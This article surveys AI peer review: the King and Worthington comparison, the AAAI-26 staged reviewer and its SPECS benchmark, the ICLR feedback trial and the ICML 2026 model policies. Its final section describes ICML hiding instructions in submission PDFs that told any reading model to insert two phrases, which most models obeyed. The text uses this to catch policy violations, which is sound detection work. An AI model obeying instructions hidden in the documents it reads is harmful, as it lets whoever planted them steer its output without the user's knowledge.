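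Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper at its highest reasoning setting, under two conditions:

- In the matched condition, it received the anonymized paper, with figures and tables, and the same guidelines as the human reviewers. It had no other tools.
- In the tuned condition, it received a prompt written for an AI reviewer and could search the web, which it did 12.4 times per review on average.

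The matched condition gives a cleaner comparison with people, while the tuned condition is closer to what a journal would probably use. King and Worthington wrote the tuned prompt before any judging and did not adjust it to the judges' scores.

Even in the matched condition, human reviewers could consult supplementary files that the model did not receive, and the model may have learned from work published after the draft. If a draft from 2019 came out as an article in 2021, for example, the model might have seen the improved version in training and could then repeat its improvements as suggestions. King and Worthington include this possibility among their robustness checks and write that AI wins however they look at the data.

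### How the judging worked

The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. King and Worthington chose a different developer's model so that the judge would not be grading reviews written by a related model. GPT-5.5 first read each paper and decided which of seven areas applied: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. A review of a paper without figures, for instance, got no grade for its comments on figures.

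The judge then chose the better review overall, chose the better one in each relevant area, and gave each review scores from 0 to 10. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the judge made the overall choice from the reviews alone, but that the researchers later repeated this step and gave the judge the full paper.

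Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten randomly selected pairs of reviews, without knowing that a model had written one of each pair.

| Judge | Comparisons | AI review preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reviews only | 134 pairs | 134 (100%) |
| GPT-5.5, with the paper | 134 pairs | at least 132 (99%) |
| Three former editors | 30 judgements of 10 pairs | 26 (87%) |

When GPT-5.5 could read the paper, it never preferred the human review in both presentation orders. The AI reviews also scored higher on average in all seven areas. King said that he and Worthington had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does.

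### Accuracy, length and style

A judge can prefer a review that is wrong, so King and Worthington checked the claims in each review against the paper. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews and cited no fabricated sources. This answers the common worry that language models invent things and state them confidently. The check measured precision, though, not the detection rate.

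The AI reviews might also have won because of their writing style. To test this, the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and compared the pairs again. According to Turner, the AI reviews kept their advantage. They also kept it when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain their lead.

These controls answer part of Musgrave's critique. He argues that the judges compared only the form of the reviews, because they did not have the papers, and that the study has no placebo test to separate form from substance. The rewritten human reviews come close to such a test, and GPT-5.5 gave nearly the same verdicts once it had the papers. His first objection still applies to the editors, because only the model repeated the comparison with the papers.

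### A paper, an AI review and a reply

Of their proposals, King and Worthington consider it most realistic for some journals to drop the "routine use of human reviews". A journal would publish an official prompt for reviewing papers. Authors would run the prompt on their paper and revise it as many times as they liked. They would then submit the paper with the final AI review and a letter explaining where they still disagree with it.

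Suppose the AI review of a survey study includes requests for a check on missing answers and a second survey in another country. The author can do the check in an afternoon and add it to the paper. The survey would take a year, so the author explains in the response letter why the paper's claim concerns only one country. The editor reads the review and the letter and decides whether the explanation is good enough.

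The editor could also request another AI review using a private prompt, presumably because authors will revise until the official review has few complaints, which makes a clean official review weak evidence of the paper's quality. Authors can't revise against a prompt they haven't seen. However, the second review won't reveal much if it uses the same model, because a model that makes an error about the paper under one prompt may well make the same error under another.

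Editors could still use human reviewers when they want them, so King and Worthington's proposal is more modest than some accounts suggest. Erz (2026), for example, summarizes it in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* as letting language models do all the peer reviewing. King and Worthington also hope that the editor's job would become more interesting and attract better people.

Musgrave gave King and Worthington's paper to Claude Opus 5.5, which responded that they overstated their conclusions and generalized too far from a limited sample. He then used their prompt and received an even better report, which asked for major revisions. He also notes that they published no AI review or reply with their paper, although they recommend that other authors submit both. His experience gives some support to both sides, since he criticizes their paper but found the AI review useful enough to cite.

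### Uniform science and the power of developers

King and Worthington acknowledge several dangers. The main one is that science could become more uniform. They cite studies in which models lean "toward the conventional, orthodox, and majoritarian ideas", and warn that AI reviews could push papers towards the same arguments and conclusions.

Human reviewers can be conventional too, but they differ from one another. A journal may reject an unusual paper because its two reviewers dislike the approach, and another journal may find reviewers who like it. If both journals use the same model, the paper is likely to meet the same objection twice. The dossier could add to the pressure to conform, because authors would revise to address the model's objections before any editor saw the paper. Even accepted papers would then move towards what the model rates highly.

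This could happen even with an unbiased model. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that when useful research habits become universal requirements, authors put more effort into signalling rigour and less into theory or exploratory work, which brings them no credit. Such habits include registering a plan in advance and testing how sensitive a result is to the researcher's choices. According to the post, even an AI tool that only shows human reviewers which checks a paper passed would create this incentive.

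The other danger concerns who sets the standard. "Should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?" King asked in an interview with Times Higher Education. A journal can write its own prompt, but it doesn't control how the model interprets "important" or "convincing", and a new version of the model could change the journal's standards without anyone at the journal deciding to. Musgrave worries that the prompts themselves could lock in whichever views dominated a discipline when AI reviewing arrived.

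King and Worthington did not measure the collective effects of switching to AI reviews, so their study does not show how large these dangers are. Their proposal offers some protection, because editors could vary their private prompts and ask people to review difficult papers. But editors would first have to recognise that a paper is difficult, and an original paper may look weak if its AI review is confident and conventional.

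### From better reviews to better journals

The experiment provides strong evidence that AI reviews can do what rapidPeer requires of its reviewers. Replacing journal reviewers requires more, and the evidence that AI reviews can do it is weaker.

**Few people judged the reviews.** The editors saw 10 of the 134 pairs and made three judgements of each. Even if all 30 judgements were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 87% would run from roughly 70% to 95%. Judgements of the same pair are not independent, so the real interval is probably wider. Still, the result probably isn't luck. Only four judgements went against the AI review, and it took two to lose a pair, so the AI review won at least eight of the ten. If each pair were a coin toss, it would win eight or more about 5% of the time.

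The editors' expertise is a bigger problem. Erz relays other critics' objection that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. Such an editor can judge whether a review is clear and thorough, but may not know whether its main objection is right. Editors at ordinary journals face the same difficulty, but they can rely on the specialist who wrote the review, which they couldn't do without human reviews.

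**The criteria reward coverage.** GPT-5.5 and the editors judged the reviews by rapidPeer's criteria, which ask for comprehensive advice. This is fair to the human reviewers, who had the same instructions. But Musgrave argues that the best human reviews find the few points that matter most rather than list every fault. A reviewer who spent two pages on one fatal flaw could easily lose to a competent list of twenty smaller problems. Matching the reviews for length and style would not correct for this.

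Erz also relays a complaint that a model generated the areas of comparison and that nobody measured whether people would have chosen the same ones. He notes that King and Worthington asked experts to check the areas. The complaint matters more for the results by area than for the overall ranking, which was judged separately.

King and Worthington describe their sample as wide-ranging and including purely qualitative studies. The critics Erz cites checked the appendix and found that nearly all the papers were quantitative. Both can be true, but if the critics are right, the study gives little reason to expect the same result at history or ethnography journals. Earlier comparisons at medical journals were mixed. People raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 papers at *BMJ Open*, while two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human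 ones on five of seven criteria. The rapidPeer study used a newer model than many earlier tests, which may explain some of the difference.

People who send a draft to rapidPeer want to know what is wrong with it, so they have little reason to trick the reviewer. Authors who need a publication have more, and King and Worthington list manipulation among the known weaknesses of AI reviewers. Their sample can't show how reliable AI reviews are when authors write to influence the model.

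**Advising authors is different from deciding what to publish.** RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a specific standard, but a journal's editor needs help judging this. Turner earlier argued for using AI for quality control while people judge novelty. He now thinks that position may be too cautious for the part of reviewing that helps authors, but he says that a person who is accountable for the choice should decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish. He also notes that King and Worthington say their results do not address this part of reviewing.

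The proposal leaves the decision to a human editor, but editors mostly follow reviewers' recommendations today. If AI reviews replace those recommendations, they will influence editors' decisions, and the experiment did not test whether those decisions would be good.

King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether revisions based on AI reviews improved the papers. Authors might ignore a long list of good suggestions, or follow all of them and make the argument harder to find. A direct test would assign papers at random to human or AI review, let the authors revise, and have specialists compare the results without knowing which kind of review each paper had received.

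Journals could test the decisions as well. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends pilot experiments that measure turnaround time, decision accuracy, reviewer effort and the treatment of novel or risky work, although it also recommends that human reviewers remain responsible for final judgements. The simplest pilot for a journal considering the dossier would be to have one editor decide from human reviews as usual and a second editor decide from the dossier alone. The journal could then examine every paper on which the two editors disagreed, including the unusual ones.

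## The case for models that assist human reviewers

Some researchers who find AI reviews useful think that models and people find different faults in a paper, so models should add to human review or improve it, and people should still decide what to publish. A model can write an extra review for the committee to read, as at AAAI's 2026 conference (AAAI-26), a scheme AAAI announced under the heading "Enhancing Scientific Review, Not Replacing Human Expertise". It can also comment on the reviews that people write, as at ICLR 2025.

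### What a different kind of reviewer adds

A model that assists human reviewers can be worse than they are and still help, as long as it finds some faults they miss, whereas a model that replaces them has to be about as good as they are. Suppose a paper has 10 serious errors, and the human reviewers find 4 of them while the model finds 3. If all 3 are among the 4, the model's review only adds more to read. If only 1 is, the editor learns of 6 errors, compared with 3 from the model alone.

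More generally, let $h$ be the share of errors that people find, $m$ the share that the model finds, and $b$ the share that both find. Together they find

$$h + m - b.$$

Adding the model gains $m - b$, and removing the people loses $h - b$. The case for assistance holds only if both differences are big enough to justify the resources they take. If people find almost nothing that the model misses, $h - b$ is close to zero, and King and Worthington are right that journals can drop routine human reviews. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because a judge's preference between two reviews doesn't measure how much they overlap.

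Someone also has to sort through the combined list, which includes both reviewers' false positives, and some criticisms take a long time to check.

Supporters of assistance also divide the work by type of judgement. In its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), AAAI describes the AI review as factual and leaves subjective judgements to people, who alone are responsible for decisions. That division is hard to keep in practice. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 list strengths and weaknesses, which involves judgement even without a score, and one stage of the system assesses how new and significant a paper is.

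### How the AAAI-26 system wrote a review

AAAI-26 was the first major conference to give every paper under full review an official AI review. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built for it. They split the work into stages because they had concluded that an ordinary model doesn't produce good reviews in one go.

The system first prepares the paper. It brings all images to the same resolution and uses a text-recognition model, olmOCR, to turn the PDF into text that preserves equations and the layout of tables. In early tests the reviewing model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so it gets both versions. The reviewing model was OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, and it went through five stages:

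- Story: what problem the paper addresses, what gap in earlier work it claims to fill, and whether the evidence supports the main claim.
- Presentation: whether the paper is clear, well organised and easy for a researcher to follow.
- Evaluations: whether the experiments use suitable comparisons, datasets, measures and statistics, and whether others could reproduce them. The model can run Python code here.
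- Correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right. The model can run code here too.
- Significance: how new and competitive the work is next to related papers, which the model looks for with a web search.

The prompt for the significance stage has the model disregard preprints and other work that has not passed peer review. This spares authors from complaints about unreviewed work, but much AI research appears first as a preprint, so the model could miss the closest earlier work.

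Each stage receives the prompts and results of all earlier stages. The model then drafts a review with a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references. Next, it checks the draft against the paper and flags unsupported claims, factual mistakes and unclear citations before writing the final version.

A smaller model, o4-mini, checked the finished reviews for offensive or biased language, clues to the authors' identities and missing sections. The researchers read every review it flagged and found several papers that had broken the anonymity rules and a few with possible ethical problems, such as software licence violations. But o4-mini did not have the papers, so it could not check whether a criticism was correct. Within the system, only the self-critique compared the finished criticisms with the paper, and the same model wrote the criticisms and ran the self-critique.

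Invented references were a small problem. Biswas and colleagues ran the 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen reviews through a checking tool and inspected the ten doubtful citations by hand. One named the wrong venue, but every cited work existed.

The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for less than $1 each. The researchers put 30% of the papers through the five stages and inspected the output before they ran the rest. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits.

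In the first phase of reviewing, each AI review appeared alongside at least two human reviews. It was labeled as AI-generated and gave no score or recommendation. Senior committee members and area chairs could use it when deciding which papers advanced to the second phase. Authors whose papers advanced could respond to the AI review as they would to any other. The system did not reply, but the human reviewers could take the response into account. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase could not respond, so they relied on committee members to notice any wrong criticism that counted against them.

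King and Worthington propose that journals let authors run the journal's system on their papers before submitting. AAAI did not allow this, and Biswas and colleagues have kept the exact prompts private to make it harder to tailor papers to the model.

### The survey of authors and committee members

Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to fill in a questionnaire about each review available to them. They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria compared, and all nine differences were statistically significant. The table shows the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

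| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raises points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggests improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggests improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Is thorough | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Contains technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
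| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Respondents thought that AI reviews found more errors in the papers and made more errors themselves. The second judgment seems to conflict with King and Worthington, who found fewer incorrect claims in AI reviews than in human ones. However, they used a newer model and checked claims against the papers instead of asking for impressions. Length could also explain some of the discrepancy, since a long review can contain more mistakes in total even if a smaller share of its claims is wrong.

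There are several reasons to discount the ratings somewhat. Participation was voluntary, and the 2,009 responses cover at most 9% of the AI reviews. People with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to answer. Everyone knew which review came from a model, and 57.8% said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful. An author may resent a human reviewer who gave the paper a low score, but the AI reviews gave no scores. (Authors whose papers were accepted had less to resent, and they also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.) The people who ran the survey had also built the system, with credits from the company whose model it used.

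The overall averages are also hard to compare because different mixes of people rated the two kinds of review. Committee members gave 71% of the responses about AI reviews but only 35% of those about human reviews. If committee members rated every review half a point higher than authors did, no matter who wrote it, AI reviews would come out 0.18 points ahead without anyone preferring them. That effect is too small to explain the largest gaps. Biswas and colleagues also compared ratings within each group, which avoids the problem, and found that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

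The survey also covered the overlap between the problems that models and people catch. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human reviewer would have had trouble catching, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Supporters of assistance would predict this pattern, in which both $m - b$ and $h - b$ are above zero. However, these are opinions about what a reviewer would have caught, and nobody counted the errors. Authors, who could compare the reviews of their own papers, split almost evenly on whether the AI review raised important points that the human reviews had left out, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing.

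Only 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. This could mean that reviewers kept their independence, or that most AI reviews contained little that mattered to the verdict. Even 13.8% would affect many papers across a whole conference. If that rate held for every reviewer and each paper had two, about a quarter of papers would have at least one reviewer who changed their mind (1 − 0.862² ≈ 0.26). The survey did not establish whether reviewers had good reasons for the change.

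The 320 usable written comments give more detail on where people are still better. The most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Respondents also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of the field. The most common praise was that the reviews turned criticisms into revisions an author could act on. One author, who was impressed overall, wrote that the review sometimes favoured "exhaustive checklists" over judging which problems affected the contribution most. Among all respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

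### Injected errors and the SPECS benchmark

Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS, after the initials of the five stages, to measure detection directly. They took 120 papers that AAAI had accepted the year before and had GPT-5.4 introduce errors into the source files, such as by removing an important comparison from the experiments or misinterpreting the data. This produced 783 altered versions, each with one error.

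The full system then reviewed each altered paper. As a baseline, the model also reviewed each one with a single prompt and no stages. A model judge credited a review only if it explicitly identified the inserted error and contained a passage to prove it. The "matching stage" column shows how often the stage for that type of error caught it before the system wrote its final review.

| Type of error | Number | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review |
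|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The stages clearly help, since the full system caught about 50% more errors than the single prompt. For four of the five error types, the final review did at least as well as the stage dedicated to that type, presumably because it can draw on all five stages. For example, a check of the equations may happen to reveal a problem with an experiment.

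The exception is significance, where the dedicated stage caught 82 of the 154 errors and the final review caught 69, so the system found some problems and then left them out. Biswas and colleagues note the omission but did not test its cause. The self-critique is a plausible cause. It compares the draft with the paper, but the evidence that a contribution is minor often lies in other papers, so the model may have cut correct points because nothing in the manuscript supported them. Or the model may have had to choose among the findings of five stages, and treated doubts about importance as less well founded than a wrong equation. Comparing the drafts from before and after the self-critique would help distinguish between these explanations.

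Some of the omissions may have been sensible. Two people checked a sample of 35 inserted errors and agreed that 22 were valid errors that a review should raise and 9 were too minor to mention. They disagreed about the other 4. Both accepted only 3 of the 7 significance errors in the sample, compared with 6 of the 7 correctness errors. If the sample is typical, a good reviewer would leave out many of the benchmark's significance errors. The sample is tiny, but it makes the drop from 53% to 45% hard to interpret as a loss of quality.

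The judge itself seems reliable. When two other people checked 40 of its verdicts, they agreed that 39 were correct.

SPECS has two gaps that matter for the case for assistance. Biswas and colleagues counted detections but not false positives, so they can't say whether the full system also made more mistakes when it found more errors. Respondents to the survey did complain of long reviews full of minor points. Biswas and colleagues also did not give the altered papers to human reviewers. Like most tests with injected errors, this one therefore measures how many planted faults a model finds ($m$), but not how many of those people would have missed ($m - b$), which are the ones that matter for assistance.

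### Feedback on human reviews at ICLR 2025

A year earlier, ICLR had a model give reviewers feedback on their reviews before the authors saw them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach, and a journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The trial provides firmer evidence of a model's effects than the AAAI survey does, because the reviews eligible for feedback were selected at random.

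The system checked each review for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It was not supposed to add new criticisms. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 each read the paper and the review and proposed feedback. A third merged the two lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty items, and a fifth formatted the result. The feedback then had to pass four automated tests, which included checks that it was constructive and did more than restate the reviewer's comment. If it failed, the system started over. If it failed again, the system sent nothing. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

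The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews were eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, the system posted comments that only that reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could read. Reviewers knew that a model had written the feedback and could ignore it.

Of the 22,467 eligible reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The model judged that 2,692 didn't need any, and the feedback for 829 failed the tests. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, while those in the control group revised 9.4%. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the feedback, because it leaves out reviews that were already well written. But even if reviewers had revised none of the other 3,521 eligible reviews, the rate for all eligible reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback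 raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

The researchers also used Claude to compare the versions. By that comparison, 89% of the reviewers who revised had adopted at least one suggestion. Most recipients didn't revise, so reviewers adopted only about one in six suggestions overall.

In one case, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The feedback pointed to a table in the paper with results for one Llama model, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer version and a particular dataset. The authors no longer had to repeat what was in the paper, but they had a new request to address. In another case, the reviewer complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The model suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. The model was not meant to contribute ideas, but it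 can end up doing so when it asks a reviewer to be more specific and also provides the specifics.

The system rarely corrected misunderstandings because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that showed it, so most of its feedback was about vagueness. This requirement kept invented corrections to a minimum, but it also meant the trial mainly tested whether a model can get people to write more clearly, and much less whether it can help them be right more often.

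Thakkar and colleagues tested whether the revised reviews were better by giving two AI researchers 100 pairs of reviews, each an original and its revision, without saying which was which. The researchers preferred the revision 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar present this figure as a general finding in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, but the sample included only reviews whose authors had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions. The figure is weak evidence about the average review that received feedback, which its author did not revise. Reviewers who revised also added 80 words on average, and evaluators at NeurIPS 2022 favoured padded reviews, so length may explain part of the 89%.

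The effects on the later discussion were measured across everyone in the trial and are much smaller. Authors' replies to eligible reviews were 6% longer (855 words instead of 807), and reviewers' answers to those replies were 116 words long instead of 110. During the discussion, 31.7% of reviewers who had received feedback changed a score, compared with 30.6% of those who had not. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of more engagement, and they may be right, but longer replies could also mean that reviewers asked for more.

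The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% for papers with none. The difference was not statistically significant. Given the group sizes, its 95% interval is roughly −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the trial rules out a large effect on decisions but not a modest one. Zou and Thakkar see the absence of an effect as consistent with the aim, which was to improve the discussion without arguing for or against any paper. It also means the trial offers no evidence that decisions improved.

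In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had been through the trial. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement of the paper. One had written that a paper seemed a poor fit for ICLR, and got a model-generated question about which aspects didn't fit. The question is reasonable, but a reviewer could easily read it as a demand to defend the verdict. If reviewers mostly accept help with wording and reject help with substance, this kind of assistance will improve the clarity of reviews more than their conclusions.

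### Getting the human judgement first

People who read a model's criticisms before forming their own view may stop looking for other faults. If they mostly adopt the model's points, as Saunders and colleagues' labellers did, they will find more of the faults the model finds and fewer of those it misses. The overlap $b$ will then grow until there is little reason to keep both the person and the model.

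AAAI is continuing its pilot for the 2027 conference with a system that it planned to revise based on the 2026 results. Under the 2027 rules, reviewers see the AI review only after they submit their own. This keeps the AI review from influencing their first opinions, though they can still change their minds in the discussion. AAAI also gives senior committee members a model-written summary of that discussion. The summary may need more monitoring than the AI review, because a busy senior member could read it instead of the discussion, and it could easily omit an objection that only one reviewer raised.

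ICLR does not appear to have announced that its feedback system will return for 2026 or 2027. In its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) describes using software to police reviews instead. The organisers ran two detectors of machine-written text on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors had judged to be entirely machine-written. They let the area chairs decide whether those reviews were poor, because they did not want to punish reviewers who had made sound judgements and used a model only for the wording.

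ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model on their own initiative to disclose it. They must also submit the assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model, and senior chairs can compare that assessment with the final review. AAAI and ICLR therefore have a similar safeguard, in which a person commits to a judgement before a model can influence it. ICML's *LLM Policy* has a permissive option that lets reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish the review, but not to suggest what to criticise.

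### Whether assistance saves any work

Neither scheme reduced the number of human reviews. The AAAI-26 pilot gave committee members another document to read, which some respondents found too long. At ICLR, the system prompted people to revisit reviews they thought they had finished. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT helped reviewers summarise papers and phrase their points but did not save time overall, because they had to check its output.

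The case for assistance is weakest on the shortage of experienced reviewers. A model that improves each review does nothing to ease that shortage unless it also lets people do less reviewing. A conference could assign one fewer human reviewer to each paper and keep the AI review, but that would be partial replacement, which AAAI has ruled out for its pilot.

Assistance is more likely to save work when a model or another program searches and a person can quickly confirm what it finds. ICLR used this approach in 2026 to look for invented references in submissions. Software extracted each paper's references and looked them up in databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and programme chairs checked them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and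 ICLR rejected those with confirmed fakes but allowed appeals. No committee could have looked up every reference in more than 19,000 submissions by hand, but a person can usually find out in a few minutes whether a cited paper exists. Confirming that an experiment lacks an important comparison takes longer, and confirming that a result is unimportant can require a specialist in the field.

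## The case for keeping models out of the judgement

Some researchers would keep language models out of the assessment of a paper even if the models were good at it. They mainly object to letting a model decide what is wrong with a paper and how much it matters. Few of them mind if a model corrects a reviewer's grammar or explains an unfamiliar method. After ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues asked reviewers and area chairs which reviewing activities a conference should let people use a model for, and no more than 6.7% of any group answered "none". They also asked which aspects of a paper, such as its soundness or originality, a model should help to assess, and the share answering "none" reached 27.9% in one group.

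### What researchers owe each other

Authors take up other researchers' time when they submit a paper, and in return they review other people's papers. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper, and anyone who submits four or more must review or help run the conference. An author who has a model do the reviewing gets a colleague's reading and gives nothing comparable back. One reviewer in the ICML survey hoped that the people reviewing their papers had at least read them and formed their own opinion, and thought it only fair to do the same for others.

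If review is a duty of this kind, King and Worthington's finding that AI reviews beat well-paid human ones is irrelevant to whether a model may do the reviewing. A juror can't send a better-qualified substitute to court, even if the verdict would improve.

However, researchers share the duty to review very unevenly. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, who favour supervised use of models, cite figures in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* showing that about 10% of reviewers write around half of all reviews. At five Elsevier journals, researchers accepted 43.6% of invitations to review in 2010 and 30.9% in 2017. One could conclude that a duty so many people decline is a weak reason to refuse help from models, or that conferences should enforce the duty, as ICML does.

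A second argument is that someone should be able to defend the reasons for a rejection, since an author can lose a job or a grant because of it. Both of ICML's policies on models made reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, but people can be responsible for a claim that they can't defend. When Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who had used a model whether they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews, 82.6% said they did, and about one in six did not. Kim and colleagues didn't ask the other reviewers, who may be no better. Authors also can't hold an anonymous reviewer to account themselves. Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention an ecology journal that lets reviewers sign their reviews, but only 5.6% do.

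Reviewing also teaches graduate students how to judge a paper and how their own papers will look to a stranger. Kim and colleagues cite studies of other kinds of work in which AI assistance left people with fewer chances to develop expertise, and others in which it helped them learn. They write that the effects in peer review are not well understood. If AI assistance does keep reviewers from developing expertise, better models will make the problem worse, because people will be more tempted to delegate. A field whose members rarely review will also have fewer people who can tell whether an AI review is right, and cross-grading needs such people to detect preferences that the models share.

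Confidentiality is a different kind of objection. Authors submit unpublished work on the understanding that only a few people will see it, and the NeurIPS (2026) handbook forbids reviewers to share a submission with anyone, "including any unsanctioned LLMs". Since the ban on LLMs covers only unsanctioned ones, the problem is where the text goes. A conference can largely solve that by providing its own model under a contract that stops the developer from keeping the papers or training on them, though it would still need the authors' consent.

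### Objections that better models could remove

Kim and colleagues sorted the reasons that 609 reviewers and 82 area chairs gave for not using a model. Respondents could give more than one reason. The last column was not part of the survey.

| Reason | Reviewers | Area chairs | Could a better model remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules forbade it or were unclear | 61.7% | 30.5% | No |
| Keeping one's own judgement and responsibility | 22.2% | 23.2% | No |
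| Distrust of the model's ability | 21.5% | 23.2% | Yes |
| No need for a model | 12.2% | 30.5% | Partly |
| Review is a human activity | 11.8% | 22.0% | No |

The respondents who distrusted models called the models' criticisms generic, shallow or invented. In Verma's test, four of six OpenAI models accepted nearly every paper, which supports a similar complaint that models are too lenient. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. That is still far above the conference's own rate, but it suggests that leniency depends on the model and is not inherent to AI reviewing. Verma traces the problem to values that training instils, such as benevolence and tolerance of other views. Developers could train a model differently, or a conference could ask for harsher reviews.

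Mel Andrews makes a more radical claim, which the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht reports but does not fully endorse in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (Recht, 2026). Andrews argues that any connection between a model's text and the truth is accidental, so models can't make peer review better at weeding out invalid papers. If this is right, it will remain true however much models improve. But the practical consequences are unclear, because an editor could still use a model's criticisms if they turned out to be true as often as a specialist's.

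Andrews is more persuasive in arguing that supporters of AI reviewing tend to confuse the complaint that reviewing is a heavy burden of unpaid work with the complaint that it fails to catch bad papers. A model can relieve the burden without catching any more bad papers than before.

### Two policies at ICML 2026

ICML banned reviewers from using models in 2025. For 2026, it ran two surveys of the previous year's reviewers, which drew 150 and 74 responses, and then adopted two policies side by side.

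Both ICML policies tried to keep language models out of the judgement. The strict policy prohibited them at every stage, with an exception for tools such as web search and spelling checkers that might contain one. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper's quality, list its strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors. It let them upload a submission only to a service that did not train on it and that limited how long it kept the data.

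Under ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on the strict policy for their paper, but any of them who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow it. Authors insisted on it for 29.4% of main-track papers. Among the reviewers asked for a preference, 16.2% preferred the strict policy, 33.9% the permissive one, and 49.9% would accept either. People may be somewhat keener on a ban as authors than as reviewers, though one determined author could perhaps have made the choice for a whole team.

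The rules for area chairs were less clear. ICML's instructions barred area chairs from using generative AI in their work "in any form". Yet Kim and colleagues, who include the conference's program chairs, write that area chairs received no specific guidance. Of the 160 area chairs in the survey, 46.9% had used a model for their duties. Among those who described what they did, nearly half had used it to combine the reviewers' views. An area chair's use of a model may matter more than a reviewer's, because a paper has several reviewers but usually only one area chair.

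### The hidden text and the rejected papers

To enforce the strict policy, ICML had to identify reviews that a model had helped to write. Classifiers of machine-written text are a poor basis for punishment. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five classifiers often labelled a review as machine-written when a person had written it and a model had polished it. Even a low error rate would produce hundreds of false accusations at a large conference.

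Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers set a trap with hidden instructions. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid text in the PDF instructing any model that read it to include both phrases in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

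A reviewer is very unlikely to write both phrases by chance, since the probability of drawing any given pair is below 1 in 10 billion. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of flagging even one innocent reviewer under the strict policy. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was reporting it.

ICML flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. For the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged, it also deleted the rest and removed them from the pool. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of the flagged reviewers were their reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under review.

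ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that reviewers who neglect their duties could lose every submission on which they are an author, "regardless of the merit of the submission". The penalty also falls on co-authors, who may not have known what their colleague was doing. But ICML had not assigned the strict policy to anyone who preferred the permissive one, so the flagged reviewers had all chosen the ban or said that they could accept it.

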